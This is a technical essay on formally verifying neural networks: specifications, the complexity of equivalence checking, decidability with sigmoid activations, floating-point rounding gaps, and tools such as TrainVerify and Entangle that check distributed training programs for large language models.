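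Robustness is also hard to specify for text. For images, we can define a small change as at most 0.1 per pixel, but we cannot change a word by 0.1. Replacing one word may reverse the meaning of a prompt, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. We can write triples about lists of permitted substitutions, but nobody has a formal definition of "the same question in other words".

Bollig notes that only a few works address the verification of transformers, and he leaves open what a useful specification language for them would be.

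### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes the situation that it will face next. Requirements for such systems often concern time. Bollig gives the example that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold γ, it must soon fall below it again. If "soon" means within five steps, the formula is

∀t. (x_t ≥ γ ⇒ ∃s. (t ≤ s ≤ t + 5 ∧ x_s < γ))

It quantifies over moments in time, which a triple does not mention. We can often reduce it to statements about single steps if we have an equation for the environment. Let x be a temperature, and let the controller's output y be the amount by which it changes, so that x becomes x + y. Two triples are then sufficient:

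```
{ γ ≤ x ≤ γ + 2 }   y ← f(x)   { y ≤ −0.5 }

{ x < γ }   y ← f(x)   { x + y ≤ γ + 2 }
```

The two triples together imply that if the temperature starts at or below γ + 2, it never exceeds that value. While it is at or above γ, every step lowers it by at least 0.5, so it is below γ after at most five steps. The same kind of argument proves total correctness for Hoare's division program.

We can compare two controllers in identical environments using an invariant on the gap between the two systems, as with the recurrent networks. If every gap of at most D is still at most D one step later, a gap that starts within D stays within D forever. Such a triple would show that the small differences between the two cars never accumulate into a gap larger than D.

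These proofs apply to the real system only as far as the equation for the environment is accurate. Nobody has an equation for how other drivers or pedestrians react to a car, so engineers have to make assumptions instead. In the crosswind example, Daggitt and colleagues assumed a limit on how quickly the wind changes. A solver can verify the controller's behavior under that assumption, but only wind measurements can show whether the assumption is reasonable.

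## Decidability, machine arithmetic and size

Even if a requirement can be written as a triple, it may be impossible to determine whether the triple holds. For ReLU networks and linear conditions over the real numbers, an algorithm can decide every triple, given enough time. For networks with sigmoids, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. When a solver does prove a triple, the proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds.

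### The cost of finding a violation

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that we can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if we can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For ReLU networks with linear conditions, deciding whether some input violates a triple is NP-complete, so deciding whether the triple is true is coNP-complete. A counterexample can serve as a short certificate that a triple is false, but nobody knows of a kind of certificate for true triples that is always short.

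*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* argues that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is in NP, using the violating input as the hint. The argument has a gap, because the input consists of real numbers, which could have too many digits to write down. Teuber and colleagues repair it with a method from Sälzer and Lange. Their hint contains one bit per ReLU, which specifies whether that ReLU is active. Once these bits are fixed, both networks are linear, and a linear program finds the input in polynomial time.

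The path enumeration paper shows that comparing two networks is at least as hard as checking one. It translates any question about a single network N into a question about N and a second network, which adds a small amount d\* to N's output. The amount d\* is at least ε exactly where N satisfies the conditions in the original question.

We can try this on f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. Suppose we want to know whether f(x) ≥ 0.8 for some x, and let ε = 0.1. The second network computes f(x) + d\*, where

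d = ReLU(0.9 − f(x)) and d\* = ReLU(0.2 − d)

If f(x) = 0.8, then d = 0.1 and d\* = 0.1. Since d\* increases with f(x), the two networks differ by 0.1 or more exactly where f(x) ≥ 0.8. The proof counts a difference of exactly ε as a violation. If there are several conditions, extra ReLUs select the one furthest from being satisfied. A fast method for comparing networks would therefore also check single networks quickly.

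In this construction, the second network contains a complete copy of the first, plus a few neurons. Comparing two networks can therefore be as hard as any other verification problem, even if they are almost identical. Tools that track the differences between networks do well on many practical queries, but they cannot avoid this worst case unless P = NP.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that we can decide in polynomial time whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function on all inputs. The problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more.

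Equality is easy to check for networks with one hidden layer because each neuron bends the function along a single flat boundary, where the neuron's input is zero. Two such networks can be equal only if they bend by the same amount along every boundary, and we can check the boundaries one at a time. Our f and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x) both bend only at x = 0. The slope of f increases there by 2 − 1 = 1 and the slope of g by 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, so they are different functions. The slope of ReLU(x) also increases by 1, and both f and ReLU(x) are 0 for negative x, so they are the same function. With a second hidden layer, that layer's boundaries bend wherever a neuron in the first layer switches on or off, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

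A tolerance removes this advantage. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network's single output stays below a threshold, even with one hidden layer. We can rewrite that question as one about ε-equivalence. For example, if interval bounds show that f is never below −10 on some box, then f never exceeds 4 there exactly when it stays within 7 of a network that always returns −3.

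### Sigmoid, softmax and sine

Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable. He also asked whether it stays decidable when we add the exponential function. This question has been open since the 1950s.

Nobody has proved that exponentials make verification undecidable, though people sometimes claim that this is known. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU is ln(ReLU(x) + 1), is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Tarski asked whether the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

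One direction is a direct translation. The equation y = σ(x), for a sigmoid neuron, becomes

(eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ

and similar equations describe the other activation functions. An algorithm for Tarski's theory would therefore decide every verification query.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues show that a query about networks can express logarithms. If x lies between 0 and 1, then

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

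because the terms in ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. A query can require a sigmoid neuron with input a and a tanh neuron with input b to have the same output x. If c is the output of an NLReLU neuron with input x, then a − 2b + c equals ln x. Logarithms give us multiplication of positive numbers, since p·q = r means that ln p + ln q = ln r. With some further steps, a verifier for these networks could decide all of Tarski's theory.

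This second direction needs NLReLU, which few people use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, and it could still be decidable if the answer is no. There is some reason to expect a yes, because Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

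Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the theory becomes undecidable when it contains sine as well as the exponential function, with the constants π and log 2. The equation sin(πx) = 0 is true exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can describe equations whose unknowns are whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. This argument requires sine on the whole real line, because on a bounded interval sine has only finitely many zeros and can single out only finitely many whole numbers.

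In practice, we can avoid the open question by accepting a small error. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any linear specification without quantifiers into the question of whether one output of a slightly larger network can reach 0. For example, to check that a and b are both at least 0, the larger network computes

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b)

which is 0 if both conditions are true and negative otherwise. They note that the method extends to queries about several networks. If we ask only whether the output can come within some tolerance of 0, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, and therefore decidable. If the answer is "no", there is no violation. If it is "yes", the solver may have found only a near miss.

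Softmax in the last layer of a classifier rarely complicates verification, because it does not change the order of the scores. But a transformer also uses softmax inside its attention layers and multiplies the results by other computed values, so even a tiny transformer language model cannot be expressed in linear real arithmetic.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most solvers work over the real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, give the example of 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1. Subtracting first gives 1, but adding 1 to the first 10¹⁶ before subtracting gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. They also show the same matrix product giving different results in different batches, so a network may give different outputs for the same input.

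Jia and Rinard used this mismatch to attack verified networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They searched for images that a complete verifier certified as robust by a very small margin. Near such an image, a permitted change can make the two highest scores almost equal, and rounding may then put the wrong class first. Suppose the exact scores are 5.0000001 and 5. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 5 are about 0.0000005 apart, so the computer stores both scores as 5, and an error in the last digit decides the class. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks whose weights cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results.

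Equivalence proofs have the same weakness. When ε is smaller than the rounding error, ε-equivalence over the real numbers does not describe what the computers output. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart. If two networks return 32-bit scores near 100 and ε is 0.000001, the computed scores can be within ε only if they are identical, which a proof over the real numbers does not show. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, neighbouring numbers in that range are 0.5 apart.

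A proof about real arithmetic can also cover the computed outputs if it leaves slack for rounding error. If rounding changes the output of each network by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact outputs differ by at most 0.098 guarantees that the computed outputs differ by at most 0.1. The 0.001 bound must also be proved, for every order of summation that the hardware might use. The earlier proof that f and g differ by at most 0.1 leaves no slack, so the bound fails in double precision at x = 1.

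The alternative is to model the computer's arithmetic bit by bit. Isac and colleagues cite a result showing that this makes verifying quantised networks PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

Solvers usually compute in floating point too, and their rounding can lead to wrong answers, which is more likely when the two networks are similar. If two corresponding neurons have almost the same weights, their ReLUs switch at almost the same inputs, so the region where only one of them is active is extremely thin. The path enumeration paper reports that linear programming solvers tend to be unreliable on such regions. Its tool, NNEquiv, therefore checks with exact fractions at least once before it discards a region as empty.

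VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, can catch only some of these errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers check a claimed counterexample by ignoring the output that the tool reports and running the network on the input with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. There is no such test for a claimed proof, so a violation that every tool overlooks goes unnoticed. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

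### How large the networks are

VNN-COMP also indicates the size of problem that verifiers are built for. In 2025, each team chose one of three types of rented computer. The one with the most memory had 256 GB, and the time limits for all the queries in a benchmark could add up to at most six hours. Llama 3 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and needs about 810 GB to store them at 16 bits each, which is more than any of these computers could hold in memory.

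One of the 25 benchmarks, vggnet16, is named after an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly one three-thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B. The benchmark was in the competition's extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the regular track. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify on a very small input region, where most of its ReLUs cannot switch between active and inactive.

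The type of network is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, and PyRAT, which came third, both say their tools support transformers. NNV, another entrant, now includes a method that copes better with large networks and inputs, but that method provides only probabilistic guarantees.

Experiments on verifying relations between two networks have used even smaller networks. The largest in VeryDiff's tests had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about three million weights at most, while Llama 3 405B has more than 100,000 times as many.

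### Two programs for one model

Researchers have proved one relation between networks for models with hundreds of billions of weights. It concerns two programs meant to compute the same model.

A model like Llama 3 is too large for one graphics processor (GPU), so engineers divide the calculation among thousands of them. They start from a simple version of the program that assumes a single, unlimited device, and derive a distributed version from it. Suppose the simple program multiplies two weights by two inputs and adds the results:

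y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the distributed version, one GPU computes r₁ = w₁x₁ and another computes r₂ = w₂x₂. A communication step must then add r₁ and r₂. If an engineer forgets this step, each GPU continues with only part of the sum. The program does not crash, and training may run for weeks before anyone notices.

Testing often misses such mistakes because the two versions add numbers in different orders. Their results differ slightly even when both are correct, so a small error caused by a mistake looks much like rounding. A proof over the real numbers avoids this confusion, because correct versions are exactly equal there.

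Lu and colleagues' tool TrainVerify proves this equality for one step of training, including the gradients used to update the weights. It treats the weights as unknowns, like the inputs, so one proof covers all the values that the weights take during training. If both versions start a step with the same weights and update them in the same way, they also start the next step with the same weights. The equality of the weights is therefore a loop invariant for the pair of training programs, and proving it does not require knowing what the model learns.

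TrainVerify makes the proof manageable by dividing it into stages. It uses a record of how the distributed program splits each matrix to match the pieces to parts of the original, and cuts both programs wherever such a match exists. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and proves that the outputs agree. This is Hoare's sequence rule, with "the corresponding values are equal" as the condition between stages. The difference is exactly 0 after every stage, so it cannot grow with depth as it could under the earlier rules for pairs of networks.

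TrainVerify's second way of reducing the work is to check much smaller matrices in place of the originals. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, with different numbers, so checking them all would repeat the same argument many times. Lu and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of operation they consider, the result also holds for the full-size matrices. The small matrices still need at least two terms in each sum, because with only one, a program that leaves out the others would pass the check.

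Within a stage, TrainVerify first tries to simplify both sides to the same expression, and calls the SMT solver Z3 only if this fails. Lu and colleagues ran it on a computer with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory:

| Model | GPUs in the training plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
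| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

The verification time does not depend directly on the number of weights, which the model names give in billions. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues varied the layer width from 1,024 to 16,384, and the time stayed about the same. Adding layers or dividing the work among more GPUs increased it. The eight hours for Llama 3 405B therefore do not mean that a solver searched the behaviour of a network with 405 billion weights.

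Lu and colleagues also took 14 bugs from real training systems and recreated them in plans for Llama 3 8B. TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler, the system that generated the plans. In one case, the plan split a text between GPUs but did not split the information about word positions to match, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of a text.

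The proofs do not cover rounding or the low-level programs that carry out each operation. Engineers also sometimes make the distributed version inexact on purpose. In DeepSeek-V3, each piece of text passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and the distributed version further restricts which ones it can use, to reduce communication. TrainVerify lets users replace such a shortcut with the exact calculation before the check. The proof then applies to the plan without the shortcut, which differs slightly from the plan that runs.

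Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) rely on rewriting alone in *It Takes Two to Entangle*. They check whether the simple program's outputs can be reconstructed from the distributed program's by rearranging numbers and adding up partial results. If this takes any further calculation, they consider the distributed program faulty. Their tool, Entangle, goes through the simple program one operation at a time and applies algebraic rules to look for an expression in the distributed program that matches each result. They first described the method in *Verify Distributed Deep Learning Model Implementation Refinement with Iterative Relation Inference* (2025).

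One of their examples is a bug at ByteDance. The correct program multiplies a matrix X by a matrix A. The distributed version split X into X₁ and X₂, but it also split A into A₁ and A₂, even though every GPU needed all of A. One GPU computed X₁A₁ and the other computed X₂A₂. Neither GPU computed X₁A₂ or X₂A₁, so no rearrangement of the results can recover the full product. All the matrices had the expected sizes, so checking sizes would not have caught the bug.

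Entangle took between 10 and 245 seconds on implementations of models such as GPT, Qwen2 and Llama 3. It is sound, and the expression it finds is a certificate that the outputs match. It is incomplete because it assumes that both programs run operations in the same order and with the same optimisations. Entangle may reject a correct program if an engineer merges several operations into one in only the distributed version, though Wang and colleagues encountered no such false alarms. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends rewriting to versions of a model written in different frameworks, and searches for new rules during the proof instead of relying on a fixed list.

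### Why rewriting does not compare trained networks

A tool that uses rewriting does not need to determine whether a ReLU is active. If it has shown that a and a′ are equal, then ReLU(a) and ReLU(a′) are equal too, whatever the sign of a. The same is true of softmax or any other function, so Tarski's problem does not arise either. Rewriting avoids all the case splits that make verification slow, but only because the inputs to each pair of functions are exactly equal.

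Rewriting sometimes works better than the methods for tracking differences. For f and the copy of f with its two neurons swapped, the relational rules only showed that the difference lies in [−6, 4], but a rewriting tool can use the rule a + b = b + a to prove that they are equal.

Rewriting with the rule that ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c simplifies f to ReLU(x) and g to 0.9·ReLU(x). No valid rule can make these expressions equal, because the functions are not equal. To show that they differ by at most 0.1, we need the fact that x is at most 1, and we have to reason about inequalities and the signs of the ReLUs' inputs.

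Two separately trained networks differ in this way from the first layer on. If they have the same architecture, their programs are identical and only their weights differ. TrainVerify treats the weights as unknowns that both programs share, so it could prove only that the networks would agree if they had the same weights. Pruning, rounding and retraining all change the weights, and an equivalence proof for the two networks has to bound that change.
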